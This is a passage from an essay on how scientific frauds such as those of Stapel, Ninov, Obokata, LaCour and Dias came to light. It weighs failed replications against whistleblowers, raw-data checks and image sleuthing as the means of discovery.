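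This explanation is surprising in social psychology. Schön's defenders could point to a delicate oxide layer and Hwang's to the handling of human eggs, but many of Stapel's studies involved questionnaires. Designing such a study does take some skill, because participants have to believe the cover story and the questions must not give away the hypothesis. Psychologists also had an honest precedent for results that were hard to repeat. Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012), in *What Can We Do to Reduce Scientific Misconduct?*, recall a famous 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, in which students who received one dollar for telling someone that a dull task was enjoyable later rated the task more highly than students who received twenty. Other researchers could repeat this only occasionally until they discovered that participants had to feel free to refuse and that the lie had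 to have unpleasant consequences. A doctoral student who knew this history could reasonably think that a failed attempt had missed some condition that Stapel understood.

Researchers who failed to replicate a result also had little to gain by reporting it, since journals rarely accepted replications. The three universities that had employed Stapel each set up a committee, and the committees' joint final report, translated into English as *Flawed science* (Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, 2012), has a section headed "Verification bias and missing replications". Verification bias is the habit of designing and reporting studies so that they are more likely to confirm a hypothesis than to count against it. In a field with that habit, researchers tend to see a failed replication as an experiment that still needs adjusting, and few think of writing it up.

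Publishing a failed replication could also bring trouble. In 2012 a group in Brussels reported that it could not repeat a well-known study by John Bargh, in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Stroebe and Hewstone write that Bargh responded with a blog post calling the group incompetent. They do not suggest that he faked anything, and they note that several other attempts to repeat the study succeeded. But a junior researcher who saw that exchange would have hesitated to publish a failed attempt to repeat a dean's work.

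Nobody knows how many people tried and failed to repeat Stapel's studies. The committee's phrase, "if they even attempted", suggests there were few.

### The young researchers in Tilburg

At the end of August 2011, three young researchers in Stapel's department told its head, Marcel Zeelenberg, that they suspected Stapel of falsifying data. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' final report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012), says they had spent months observing him and collecting details. Zeelenberg went directly to the rector, who immediately spoke to the three. Tilburg suspended Stapel in early September and dismissed him soon afterwards.

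Three other young researchers had already told the faculty's managers about irregularities in data sets that Stapel supplied, and two professors had noticed results that were too good to be true. Nothing came of any of these reports. Both groups of young researchers had similar concerns and took similar risks, so the later group probably succeeded in good part because they had prepared for months and their head of department passed the matter on.

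The committees then examined everything Stapel had published, with help from statisticians. Copied scores were among their strongest evidence. A psychologist's data file usually has one row per participant, in order of participant number, which generally hid the copying. When the statisticians sorted the rows by score instead, they saw that blocks of numbers in one experiment also appeared in another. For some experiments they ran simulations to find out how many identical rows chance would produce.

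They also found the same lack of random variation that had exposed Fujii. Stapel often reported several independent versions of the same experimental condition, and in one article their averages agreed to four decimal places. He had in effect invented his own replications, as Roediger had warned a forger could do. Questionnaires filled in by hand nearly always have a few blanks, but some of Stapel's had none. In published work from the same field, the experimental condition accounted for an average of 22% of the variation in people's scores, compared with 85% or even 95% in some of his papers.

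Many of the missing experiments had supposedly taken place in schools. Stapel admitted that many of these had never happened, and the committees thought practical obstacles would have made some of them hard to carry out. They had similar doubts about his studies in railway stations, on trains and among judges. He also took advantage of having worked at two universities, telling doctoral students in Tilburg that he could have a study run in Groningen, and those in Groningen that the Tilburg laboratory could do it. The students could have exposed him by checking with the other university, but they had no reason to do so.

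Levelt (2013), who chaired the Tilburg committee, gave a final count of 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications and reported serious evidence of fraud in another ten. Ten doctoral dissertations completed under Stapel also used at least some fraudulent data. No original data survived from his years in Amsterdam in the 1990s, so the committees judged those papers from the published statistics alone. Stapel said he did not remember committing fraud there.

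### Invented effects that may be real

Some of Stapel's colleagues thought that some of his effects might exist anyway. The psychologist Zwaan (2015) argued that the fraud has no bearing on whether the hypotheses are true. Stroebe and Hewstone explained that a forger might often guess right because he stays close to what is already known, so his predictions are at least as plausible as an honest researcher's. They quoted Stapel's autobiography, which says that other people often replicated his inventions and that what he had fantasised "became true". One of the committees suspected that his doctoral work was fraudulent, but Stroebe and colleagues wrote that researchers had sometimes replicated findings from it, at least by testing the same idea in a different way.

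This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Stapel is not a reliable witness, and even if he reported his correspondence accurately, it would have overstated how often his results were replicated, because people who succeed in repeating a famous professor's experiment like to tell him, while those who fail and blame themselves tend to stay quiet. Some of the successes may also have been false, since researchers who keep adjusting a study until it works will sometimes get the expected result by chance.

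Stapel and the Dutch researcher Gün Semin, who knew nothing of the fraud, reported that reading adjectives makes people attend to the whole of a picture, while reading verbs makes them attend to its parts. After Stapel was exposed, Hans IJzerman and three colleagues looked for this effect in twelve experiments and found no sign of it. Stapel clearly did not always guess correctly when he invented results, though some of his other claims may be true.

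Fujii was right that granisetron prevents nausea. Pooled trials by other researchers also showed a benefit, though a smaller one than he reported. A hospital that repeated one of his placebo trials would probably have found a benefit and counted the replication as a success. It would have needed a much larger study to detect his exaggeration. About 25% of the untreated patients in his trials felt sick, so his relative risk of 0.40 implies a rate of 10% with the drug, and the other researchers' 0.64 implies 16%. Reliably distinguishing those rates takes nearly 500 treated patients in each group. In each of Fujii's own placebo trials, between 20 and 90 patients supposedly received granisetron.

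## Four cases in which trying to repeat the result led to exposure

Fujii and Stapel kept publishing for years while other people's results contradicted theirs. Robert Gullis, a young British biochemist, was exposed only a few months after his former colleagues tried to repeat his work in late 1976. Failed replications also preceded the exposure of the physicist Victor Ninov, the stem cell biologist Haruko Obokata and the political scientist Michael LaCour. In all four cases, people needed something besides the failed replication before they could say that anyone had committed misconduct, even though these are some of the best cases for the belief that replication catches fraud.

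### Robert Gullis and the four supervised attempts

Gullis spent two years at the Max Planck Institute for Biochemistry near Munich, studying how opiate drugs affect nerve-like cells. His superior, Bernd Hamprecht, thought him "probably the most diligent man I've ever known", according to Time's *Violating Nature*, and co-authored four of his papers. Gullis left in September 1976. He had reported raised concentrations of a substance, but his co-authors could not find them when they repeated the tests later that year.

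Gullis's colleagues were better placed than most replicators because they had worked alongside him in the institute where he said he had got the results. They could still have blamed their own technique for failing to repeat them, as Spector's colleagues at Cornell might have done, but Hamprecht ruled that out by insisting that Gullis come back from London and do the experiments himself, under supervision. Gullis failed four times and then admitted that he had invented the data.

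In February 1977 *Nature* printed letters from Gullis and Hamprecht. NZPA-Reuter's *More art than science* quotes Gullis's explanation that his published curves and values were "mere figments of my imagination". He said he had been so convinced of his ideas that he wrote them down as if they were results, and he denied having done it to advance his career. He also disowned four earlier papers, the first from 1973, written with a senior lecturer at the University of Birmingham. Hamprecht told reporters that lies in science are soon found out, but nobody seems to have challenged the Birmingham papers before Gullis confessed, though they had been in print for up to four years.

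The first failure prompted Hamprecht to look for evidence. Gullis's own failures then came close to proving the fraud, since he could hardly blame them on lacking the skill to get the original results. But honest researchers can also fail to reproduce their own results, as Roediger and McDermott did with their memory test. If Gullis had said that the cells had changed, or that he was out of practice, Hamprecht would have had a strong suspicion but would still have needed the notebooks. Racker supervised new experiments on Spector's work in much the same way, but the results were mixed and Spector denied fraud. Gullis's case was settled by his confession, which Hamprecht could not have counted on.

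### Victor Ninov and element 118

Physicists make the heaviest elements a few atoms at a time and normally accept a new one only after a second experiment has confirmed it. So when a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced element 118 in 1999, other laboratories were bound to look for it.

The team fired krypton nuclei, which have 36 protons each, at a target of lead, whose nuclei have 82. If a krypton nucleus fuses with a lead nucleus, the new nucleus has 118 protons and survives for a tiny fraction of a second. It then emits an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons, and becomes element 116. That nucleus emits another alpha particle, and so on down the periodic table. Magnets would separate any nucleus of element 118 from the beam and steer it into a silicon detector, where it would come to rest. Each later alpha particle would register at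 the same spot.

The team's evidence for element 118 was three decay chains, each a series of detector signals that agreed in position, had the right energies and followed each other at the right intervals. The chains closely matched a theorist's predictions. Ninov was the first of the paper's 15 authors, and in 1999 he was the only one who knew how to run the analysis program.

GSI, a German laboratory for heavy-ion research, looked for the element that summer and found nothing. RIKEN, a Japanese research organisation, tried in the autumn with a different isotope of krypton and again in February 2000 with the same one, without success. A French attempt also failed.

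Unlike the laboratories that tried to make Schön's transistors, these groups could calculate how strongly their failures counted against the original result. Berkeley Lab's formal investigation, which reported in 2002, estimated that the original experiment had used 1.6 × 10¹⁸ krypton ions to produce four chains, including one that the team had left out of the paper. GSI and RIKEN together had used 4.9 × 10¹⁸ ions, so at Berkeley's rate they should have seen about twelve chains.

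A rate based on four atoms is itself very uncertain, so it is safer to ask a different question. Suppose that the true rate was the same in all three laboratories. Berkeley had supplied 1.6 of the 6.5 × 10¹⁸ ions, so the chance that all four atoms would turn up there is:

(1.6 / 6.5)⁴ ≈ 0.004

That is about one in 270, which is strong evidence that something was wrong. But the investigators at Berkeley Lab wrote that the failures did not, by themselves, rule out real events, because the production rate might depend sharply on the beam's energy or on other conditions. Physicists at GSI and RIKEN had tried to match those conditions as closely as they could but could not be sure they had succeeded.

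The Berkeley team, which had the original apparatus, tried again in the spring of 2000. It should have seen about three chains but saw none, an outcome with a probability of e⁻³, or 5%, when three are expected. The laboratory then asked four of its own scientists, led by I-Yang Lee, to explain the discrepancy. Ninov was among the people who helped them investigate. Their draft report of January 2001 lists eleven possible explanations, including the wrong krypton isotope in the beam, electrical noise from power supplies and a mistake in the analysis code, but does not list fabrication.

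Lee's group recommended above all that the team complete an independent analysis of the old and new data. Nobody seems to have done so for another five months. Meanwhile, the team ran the experiment again, and in May 2001 Ninov announced a new chain. By then several colleagues had learned to analyse the data themselves. According to Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002), they looked for his chain with their own programs and could not find it, and nobody had seriously suspected fabrication before that run.

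### The raw data and the published chains

A senior member of the team, Darleane Hoffman, then led a search of all the data since 1999. The detector's signals had been recorded on magnetic tape. Ninov's program read copies of the tapes and printed lists of signals that might belong together, and he presented the chains to the team from these lists or from handwritten notes. If the chains were real, their signals should have been on the tapes. Several people searched with different software, and none of the published chains was there. Ninov took part in the search and could not find them either.

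The laboratory retracted the claim in July 2001. Physics Today's *Element 118 Bows Out* reported that the team was still trying to work out why the chains had appeared in the first analysis. A bug could have created them, or someone could have deleted real signals from the tapes. A technical committee under the physicist Gerald Lynch spent the next few months on those questions.

The 2001 chain was the easiest to check. A log file contained two analyses of the same data from the afternoon of 7 May. In the 12:54 analysis, a heavy nucleus landed on strip 12 of the detector, and an alpha particle followed at the same place 0.137 milliseconds later, then two more. The 15:03 analysis, which matched the raw data, showed the same nucleus on strip 2. The first alpha particle came 932 milliseconds after it, and the other two were absent.

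A software fault could not easily explain this difference. The program kept time by adding up all the intervals since the start of the run, so a mistake in one interval would have shifted every later time. But the two analyses gave identical times for the signals before and after the supposed chain. According to the log, the 12:54 analysis had also read 200 megabytes in five seconds, which was faster than the computer could read data. Somebody had edited a listing and pasted it into the log.

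The committee could follow the editing of one of the published 1999 chains step by step. The raw tape held three signals, the second 139 milliseconds after the first and the third 666 milliseconds after the second. The person who edited the files shortened these gaps to about 0.9 and 4.9 milliseconds and added two entries, one of them the heavy nucleus that was supposed to have started the chain. Two of the intermediate versions survived by luck, because the text editor recorded every keystroke during a session and deleted that record only if the user quit normally.

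Ninov denied fabricating anything. He said that his passwords were widely known, and suggested that colleagues had removed real events from the tapes after other laboratories failed to confirm the discovery. But a log from 15 April 1999 showed an analysis of the data that supposedly contained the first two chains, and neither chain was there. The log was made only days after the run, months before any other laboratory tried to confirm the discovery. The investigators concluded that only Ninov could have made it, and that he had still presented both chains to his colleagues.

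The decay times were suspicious too. Radioactive decay is random, so a few atoms of the same kind should decay after quite different intervals. When a member of the team simulated the experiment a million times, fewer than 1% of the runs gave times as tightly clustered as the published ones. The same lack of scatter exposed Fujii, but here the investigators treated it only as supporting evidence.

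In Berkeley Lab's *Results of Element 118 Experiment Retracted* (2001), the laboratory's director, Charles Shank, said, "Science is self-correcting." He had more reason to say so than most people who do. The team wrote in its retraction that it had reanalysed the old files because later experiments found no chains. The failed replications therefore started the search for evidence before many people suspected fraud. But the investigators found it "incredible" that none of Ninov's co-authors had checked the raw data before publishing. That check could have exposed the fabrication in May 1999, without a second experiment.

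Checking the raw data would also have caught a forgery that replication missed. Ninov had worked at GSI before he moved to Berkeley. In 2001, GSI physicists rechecked the data behind their discoveries of elements 110, 111 and 112 and found that two of the published decay chains were not in the raw files. All three elements were real, and GSI did not have to withdraw any of its main conclusions.

### STAP cells and the order of events

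A scandal at RIKEN began thirteen years later, in January 2014, when Haruko Obokata, a biologist at its centre in Kobe, and her colleagues published two papers in *Nature* about a remarkably easy way to make stem cells. They said they had taken white blood cells from the spleens of newborn mice, put them in a weak acid for about half an hour and grown them in a dish. Within days, some of the surviving cells could supposedly turn into any tissue. They called the process stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency, or STAP.

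Almost any stem cell laboratory could get the mice and acid needed to try Obokata's method, whereas Hwang's rivals had needed human eggs. Paul Knoepfler, a biologist at the University of California, Davis, invited researchers to post their attempts on his blog, and within three weeks of publication it listed eight failures. *Nature*'s news team asked ten prominent stem cell scientists, and none had succeeded. Most of these researchers had used different cell types from Obokata's, though, so their failures were weaker evidence against her result.

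During the same weeks, anonymous readers were examining the pictures in the papers. They noticed that somebody had spliced a lane into a photograph of a gel, and that two pictures of what should have been different placentas looked alike. The order of events shows how little RIKEN's case against Obokata depended on the replications:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late January 2014 | *Nature* publishes the two papers |
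| First half of February | Readers point out the problems with the pictures |
| Mid-February | RIKEN opens an inquiry; the first informal reports of failed attempts appear |
| Early March | RIKEN releases more detailed instructions; readers trace other pictures to Obokata's doctoral thesis, and a co-author calls for retraction |
| 1 April | RIKEN's committee finds Obokata guilty of misconduct over the gel and the thesis pictures |
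| May | A group in Hong Kong publishes a failed attempt |
| July | *Nature* retracts both papers |
| December | RIKEN reports that its own attempts, including Obokata's, have failed; a second committee identifies the cells |
| September 2015 | Seven laboratories publish their failed attempts together |

The committee reached its April finding by comparing images, without having to decide whether STAP cells existed. The thesis pictures were especially damaging because they came from an experiment that had not used acid. *Failure to replicate the STAP cell phenomenon* (De Los Angeles et al., 2015) gave the most thorough account of the replications, covering 133 failed attempts in seven laboratories. If the method had worked one time in ten, the chance of 133 failures in a row would be 0.9¹³³, or less than one in a million. But *Nature* had retracted the papers more than a year before this count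 appeared.

The early failures did make people more suspicious. A method that sounded so easy should have worked for somebody, and each new failure reported on Knoepfler's blog made it harder to dismiss the problems with the images as carelessness. The failures may also have encouraged readers to keep checking the papers, though the first complaints about images came too early for the failures to have influenced them much.

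Even in this case, lack of skill soon became an excuse for failed replications. In February the cloning expert Teruhiko Wakayama, one of Obokata's co-authors, said that he had made STAP cells once at RIKEN after she taught him, but never since moving to another university. In March RIKEN warned in its instructions that the procedure was less simple than it seemed. In April Obokata told a press conference that she had made the cells more than 200 times. Defenders of Spector or Sezen could have offered much the same explanation.

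RIKEN then gave Obokata the test that Hamprecht had given Gullis. She worked under video cameras from July to November and could not produce the cells. Unlike Gullis, she did not confess. She resigned and continued to defend the phenomenon, so RIKEN still had to explain what the original cells had been. Its second committee sequenced samples left in the laboratory's freezers and found ordinary embryonic stem cells from lines that the laboratory already had. This explained why colleagues who tested the cells had been so impressed, but the committee could not establish who had mixed in the stem cells.

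### Michael LaCour and the survey nobody could match

In December 2014 *Science* published *When contact changes minds*, by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a well-known political scientist at Columbia. They reported that a doorstep conversation of about twenty minutes could make voters more favourable to same-sex marriage. If the canvasser was gay, the change lasted at least nine months and spread to others in the household. Volunteers from a Los Angeles gay rights organisation really did canvass voters. LaCour said he had recruited thousands of voters to answer a series of online surveys before and after the visits. Green had not handled the survey data.

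AISSR, a social science institute at the University of Amsterdam, cites the LaCour case as an example of criticism and replication uncovering fraud. This is fair, but the two people who uncovered the fraud had not yet tested LaCour's main finding. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, wanted to test whether canvassing could also reduce prejudice against transgender people. They admired LaCour's study and planned to copy its methods. When they started a pilot in May 2015, far fewer voters agreed to take the surveys than LaCour had reported.

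Broockman and Kalla first thought that LaCour's survey company had some skill they lacked, so they contacted it and asked for the employee who had supposedly run the project. The company said that it had never heard of the project or the employee, and that it could not have done much of what LaCour described. The belief that the original researcher had some special skill protected him in most of the other cases, but here it led to the discovery because LaCour had attributed the skill to an outside firm that other researchers could contact.

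Broockman and Kalla went back to the data, which LaCour had made available, and worked with Peter Aronow, a political scientist at Yale. Within days they had written *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*. Many of the irregularities involved a "feeling thermometer", a question that asks people to rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Before the canvassing, the answers in LaCour's study had almost exactly the same distribution as those in an existing national survey from 2012, including the large clusters at round numbers such as 50. A standard way to compare two sets of answers is to find the largest gap between their cumulative curves:

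D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of people in each survey who gave an answer of x or lower. Two random samples from the same population will have a small D. But LaCour's voters supposedly came from particular neighbourhoods in and around Los Angeles, and there was no reason for their feelings about gay people to match the whole country's. The obvious explanation was that his answers had come from the national survey.

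The later rounds of LaCour's data also looked wrong. When real people answer the same question twice, many give the same number and a few give a very different one, perhaps because they misread the scale or were in a bad mood. In LaCour's data, the changes between rounds followed a smooth bell-shaped curve, with hardly any of these erratic answers. A computer could easily produce this pattern by adding a small random number to each first-round answer. The answers were also far more stable between rounds than in similar surveys.

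Green asked *Science* to retract the paper as soon as he had seen the evidence and LaCour had failed to produce the original survey data. The journal retracted it before the end of May. LaCour admitted lying about the study's funding and about paying participants, but said he stood by the results.

Broockman and Kalla had noticed the strange stability and the high response rate while planning their own study, but set their doubts aside. Jesse Singal, who reconstructed the affair for *New York* magazine, found that Broockman had been uneasy for well over a year and that friends had advised him to keep quiet. The failed pilot led the two students to look for evidence. It also gave them a respectable reason to ask questions, since they only wanted to know how to get more people to answer a survey.

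If Broockman and Kalla had found a cheaper way to recruit voters and gone straight to the canvassing, they might never have exposed LaCour. In 2016 they reported in *Science* that a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Many readers would have taken that result as support for LaCour's.

### Why these attempts led somewhere

People are more likely to try to repeat a result if doing so takes few resources or if their field requires it. Gullis's co-authors already worked with the cells, and repeating STAP took little more than mice. A search for element 118 took weeks on an accelerator, but physicists would not accept the element without one. LaCour's study fits less well, because copying it was expensive and nobody had to do it. Broockman and Kalla did it because they wanted to use the method. Unlike the editors whom Peterson and Panofsky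 interviewed, they needed to keep the procedure the same, or at least the part that gave LaCour his high response rate.

It also helps if the replicators know exactly what they should see. Physicists could work out how many chains of element 118 to expect from a given number of ions, and LaCour had reported a response rate that a pilot could check in about a week. The STAP result was harder to judge. The mice carried a gene that made cells glow green as they turned into stem cells, but dying cells can also glow faintly, so a hopeful researcher might mistake them for a success. But a precise prediction is not enough. Schön gave exact charge densities for his superconductors, and physicists who could not reach them concluded that they needed better oxide layers.

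These frauds were exposed quickly, but lack of skill was not as easy to rule out as that might suggest. The element 118 investigators accepted that GSI and RIKEN might have missed some condition, and Obokata's defenders could point to her supposed knack. In three of the cases, this excuse became much weaker when the original researchers could not repeat their own results. Gullis failed with his own experiment, the Berkeley team failed with its own separator, and Obokata failed in front of the cameras. A repeat by the original researchers is more informative than a stranger's failure, provided that someone watches closely enough to prevent a second forgery. Ninov's colleagues did not watch him closely in 2001, but they could read the data themselves.

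Records mattered most. The Berkeley tapes, the frozen cells at RIKEN and LaCour's data file all let people go from failing to reproduce a result to explaining specifically what was wrong with the original. Gullis is the exception, because he confessed before anybody had to rely on his records. Schön had left his critics almost no such records. But records help only if somebody thinks to check them, and Ninov's tapes went unchecked for two years.

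These conditions are at best a reasonable guess, since they rest on so few cases, all chosen because a failed attempt came before the exposure. The position of the people who failed to repeat the result may have mattered just as much. Hamprecht could call Gullis back to Munich, and the managers at Berkeley could lock up the tapes and appoint a committee. Broockman and Kalla had no such authority, but Green took their evidence seriously and was willing to retract his own paper. Kranke and his colleagues had stronger statistics against Fujii in 2000 than most replicators get, but they could only write to a journal.

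## How forty frauds were discovered, and what the cases have in common

Hamprecht had unusual authority over Gullis, so his success is weak evidence of how frauds normally come to light. After the Stapel affair, the social psychologists Wolfgang Stroebe, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears looked at a larger set of cases because they thought it unwise to base reforms on one scandal. Their 2012 paper, *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, tabulates forty frauds and how each was discovered. Only four entries, those for Gullis, Spector, Sezen and Ninov, include a failed replication.

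### Counting the routes to discovery

The paper's abstract says that whistleblowers with inside information exposed most of the frauds. That is slightly too strong, since only about half of the forty entries list a whistleblower. (The table also misdates Ninov's exposure. The Berkeley team retracted its claim in July 2001, and the laboratory's formal investigation reported in 2002.)

Stroebe and his colleagues credit failed replication with the discovery in only two of the forty cases, or 5%. The forty are not a random sample of exposed frauds, and even if they were, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

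The number of frauds discovered through replication also depends on what counts as discovery. Failed replications led people to Ninov's raw data and Spector's gels, which supplied the proof. Replication might be credited with all four cases, or with only Gullis's if the definition is strict.

The categories also overlap, because the person who fails to repeat a result may be the insider who reports it. The Transmitter's *A scientific fraud. An investigation. A lab in recovery* (2025) describes a postdoctoral researcher who reported that neurons could produce a protein called NPAS4 in their far-reaching branches. The work led to a paper in *Cell*, more than $1.4 million in grants and a post at the University of Utah. Nobody else in the laboratory could replicate it, but they always had a technical explanation for the failure, and for years the problem passed from one trainee to the next. In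 April 2023 a colleague named Heinz, who had also failed to replicate the result, went through the postdoc's raw data, and what he found led to a retraction and a resignation. It would be partly correct to classify this case as failed replication, whistleblowing or data checking.

### What a list of frauds leaves out

Stroebe and his colleagues used a convenience sample, forty cases that were easy to find, and such cases tend to be notorious. *A scoping review of the literature featuring research ethics and research integrity*, published in 2021, collected 500 detailed case descriptions from 388 articles. The ten most frequently described cases appeared in 132 of those articles. Most investigations are confidential, and their findings often stay confidential after they end.

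Official findings are not a steady source of cases either. The US Office of Research Integrity usually publishes about ten findings of misconduct a year, but by mid-December 2025 it had published only two that year. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* links the drop to staff cuts and changes of leadership. The lower count is not evidence that misconduct became less common.

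A more serious problem is that any count of this kind omits fabricated results that merely fail to replicate. Suppose a chemist reports a made-up reaction, three groups fail to make it work, and everyone moves on. Replication has stopped the false claim from spreading, which is much of what scientists want from it, but the fraud goes undetected. The table of forty can therefore show what share of exposures began with a failed replication, but not how often failure to replicate a fabricated result leads to exposure, because nobody has a list of all the fabricated results that failed to replicate.

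Nobody caught the forgers in the cases missing from the table, so those cases give little support to the belief that replication catches forgers. But they suggest that replication limits the damage from fraud more often than the table implies.

### Strangers who check pictures and numbers

Later writers have repeated the 2012 finding more often than they have tested it. *Addressing researcher fraud* (Kennedy, 2024) still names whistleblowing by someone close to the research as the most common source of allegations, but cites the forty cases in support. It also calls replication "generally ineffective" at detecting or deterring fraud, relying partly on the same study, so neither statement is an independent confirmation.

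A new count would probably credit a larger share of discoveries to outsiders who check published papers for copied images and impossible numbers. Many post their findings on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a paper. According to Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing*, such comments often triggered the investigations behind recent retractions. Journals retracted more than 14,000 papers in 2023 and more than 9,000 in 2024. Those totals include retractions for reasons other than fraud, and they do not show how each problem was discovered.

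Brookes, one of these outsiders, recalls in *Misconduct detection* (2025) that he started a blog in 2012 to report suspicious papers and closed it the next year under legal threats. By then the blog had covered 274 papers, and another 220 were waiting. Journals later corrected or retracted the covered papers seven times as often as those still waiting. He had not chosen the order at random, and he may have published the clearest cases first. But someone had already spotted problems in both groups, so much of the difference probably came from making the problems public. A failed replication likewise has little influence if nobody publishes it.

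Image checking has limits too. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* used human inspection and a program called Imagetwin to flag 40% of the articles it examined on one kind of bleeding around the brain. The researchers could not easily tell an honest mix-up from misconduct in any single paper, so 40% is not a rate of fraud. They also note that nobody can tell from the pictures when someone has photographed two separate areas of one slice of tissue and labeled them as different animals. A tally based on image checks will contain many copied images, just as one based on famous scandals will contain many whistleblowers.

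Systematic searches at least avoid the bias towards famous names. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* draws on a survey in which people inspected 20,621 papers by eye, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It warns that retractions make a poor sample because they depend on how closely people watch a field and how willing journals are to act.

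Image checking has also led to retractions of papers by powerful scientists. Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026) counted 32 retractions by November 2026 for Eliezer Masliah, a former director of neuroscience at the US National Institutes of Health. Fifteen of them came that year.

Discovery often depended on both an insider and an image check. Rice University began investigating the chemist Ariel Fernández in 2009 after a graduate student reported a manuscript containing images pasted from other people's unrelated papers. The copied images were the evidence, but the student had to recognise and report them. In May 2025 a judge upheld a proposed 15-year ban on federal funding, according to The Scientist's *Scientist Accused of Faking NIH Email in Misconduct Case*. Fernández denies misconduct.

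### Ranga Dias and the room-temperature superconductors

The case of Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, is a good recent test of the older pattern. His claims were as spectacular as Schön's, other laboratories failed to repeat them, and by then physicists knew Schön's story well. One referee warned *Nature* against another "Schön affair", according to *Superconductivity scandal* (Garisto, 2024), a long investigation for the journal's news team.

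Most superconductors work only at extremely low temperatures. In October 2020 Dias and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen, known as CSH, became superconducting at 288 kelvin, or about 15 °C. Physics World gives the pressure as about 260 gigapascals, roughly 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Researchers reach such pressures by squeezing a tiny sample between two diamonds. Chemistry World reported that only a handful of laboratories could repeat an earlier experiment at about 170 gigapascals, partly because hydrogen seeps into the diamonds and breaks them. Few people could test the new claim, and anyone who tried and failed could have blamed the difficulty of the experiment.

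Jorge Hirsch, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, examined the data instead. Undark's *A potential triumph in physics dogged by accusation and doubt* (2023) reports that he noticed suspiciously smooth plots and opaque methods on the day he first saw the paper. He pressed Dias for the raw magnetic measurements and waited more than a year for them. These measurements should change sharply when a material becomes superconducting. In January 2022, he and Dirk van der Marel, a retired Geneva professor, reported that the gaps between data points were all exact multiples of 0.16555 nanovolts.

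Dias and his co-author Ashkan Salamat replied that the regular gaps came from subtracting a background signal, a step their paper had not mentioned. On their account:

published signal = raw signal − background

James Hamlin, a physicist at the University of Florida who reviewed the data for *Nature*, proposed that Dias had worked in the opposite direction:

"raw" signal = published signal + added noise

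Noise can help show whether published data came from the raw data or the raw data came from the published data. Subtracting a background does not normally remove random noise from a measurement, and a separately measured background adds its own noise. A genuine published curve should therefore be at least as noisy as its raw data, unless somebody has smoothed it. Brad Ramshaw of Cornell, another reviewer, thought the simplest explanation was that somebody had generated the data by hand. Van der Marel and Hirsch independently concluded that July that the raw data must have come from the published data.

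Two of *Nature*'s four reviewers had found no evidence of misconduct, so the case was not obvious even to specialists who had the data. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, citing a loss of confidence in the magnetic data. The notice did not mention fabrication, so anyone who later classified retractions from the notices could easily have missed it.

In March 2023 *Nature* published a second claim, that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen superconducted at room temperature and, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, at a pressure 100 times lower than before. The lower pressure made this claim much easier to test. Several groups tried within months, and nearly all found no sign of room-temperature superconductivity.

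The exception was a group that measured the resistance of samples from Dias's own laboratory and reported results that supported him. This inspection of the original material was misleading. Dias's students had also seen the resistance drop in a few samples, but they could not get the same result twice from a single sample, and one of them feared that a broken probe was giving false readings. Inspectors who use the same kind of measurement can repeat an honest measuring error.

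The published method made the failures harder to interpret. According to a memorandum one of the students wrote at the time, the draft described how to synthesise the compound, although the group had taken all its measurements on samples it had bought. Dias submitted the paper with that description still in it. Anyone who followed the recipe and failed had tested a procedure the original experiment had not used, and might reasonably have wondered whether the recipe was at fault.

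### What the students and the university added

The students told Garisto that they had made samples of CSH but had never seen signs of superconductivity in them. Dias sent them the manuscript at 5.13 one afternoon in July 2020 and submitted it at 8.26 that evening. When they asked about the data, he said he had collected it before he came to Rochester. They found this odd but trusted him.

They objected much more strongly to the lutetium paper. One student said that none of the pressures in the draft matched anything the group had measured. According to the memorandum, Dias replied, "Pressure is a joke." He told them to accept the draft or take their names off it. The students gave in, and one later explained that Dias could have made the rest of their life miserable.

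In the summer of 2023, students in Ranga Dias's laboratory compared the paper's supposed raw data with the lab's own files. They found that somebody had tidied the resistance measurements, and that the background subtraction in the magnetic data had inverted an unpromising curve. Despite a cease-and-desist notice from Dias, the students wrote to *Nature* asking it to retract the paper. Eight of the eleven authors signed the letter, and the journal retracted the paper in November.

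Science News wrote that the retraction surprised few scientists after so many failed attempts to reproduce Dias's results. But the students had complained about the draft in April 2022, nearly a year before outsiders could read the paper and try to replicate its results. They had other reasons to act in 2023. They feared their theses would be full of fabricated data and had discovered that Dias was hiding his correspondence with *Nature* from them. The failed replications may have made it easier for them to speak up, though that is a guess.

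The university had already investigated the CSH work three times without finding misconduct. The students say nobody interviewed them for those inquiries, and a physicist blogging at the University of Göttingen (2024) drew the lesson "If in doubt ask the students." A fourth inquiry, led by outside experts, took ten months and considered 16 allegations, according to The Hindu. The experts examined files from the laboratory's computers and interviewed Dias and his collaborators. They found evidence of misconduct in four papers and a grant proposal, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot.

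The university's reason for trying a fourth time is less clear. Pesquisa FAPESP says the National Science Foundation, which had funded Dias, demanded it. When McGoron (2025), in *Ranga Dias Lawsuit Files*, asked the agency for its records, it would neither confirm nor deny that any existed. Dias has denied misconduct. By November 2024 he no longer worked at Rochester.

### The cases side by side

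The periods in this table are approximate, and run from the first known false report to public exposure.

| Case | Who tried to repeat the work | How people explained failure | How long the fraud lasted | What supplied the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | At least a dozen laboratories | His "magic hands" and better crystals | Up to four years | Identical noise in graphs, recovered files |
| Hwang | Hardly anyone outside Korea | Scarce eggs, Korean dexterity | Nearly two years | Copied photographs, DNA tests, staff testimony |
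| Spector | A collaborator and his student | His "golden touch" | Under two years | Iodine on the original gels |
| Sezen | Students in her own group | The students' lack of skill | Several years | An investigation of her data |
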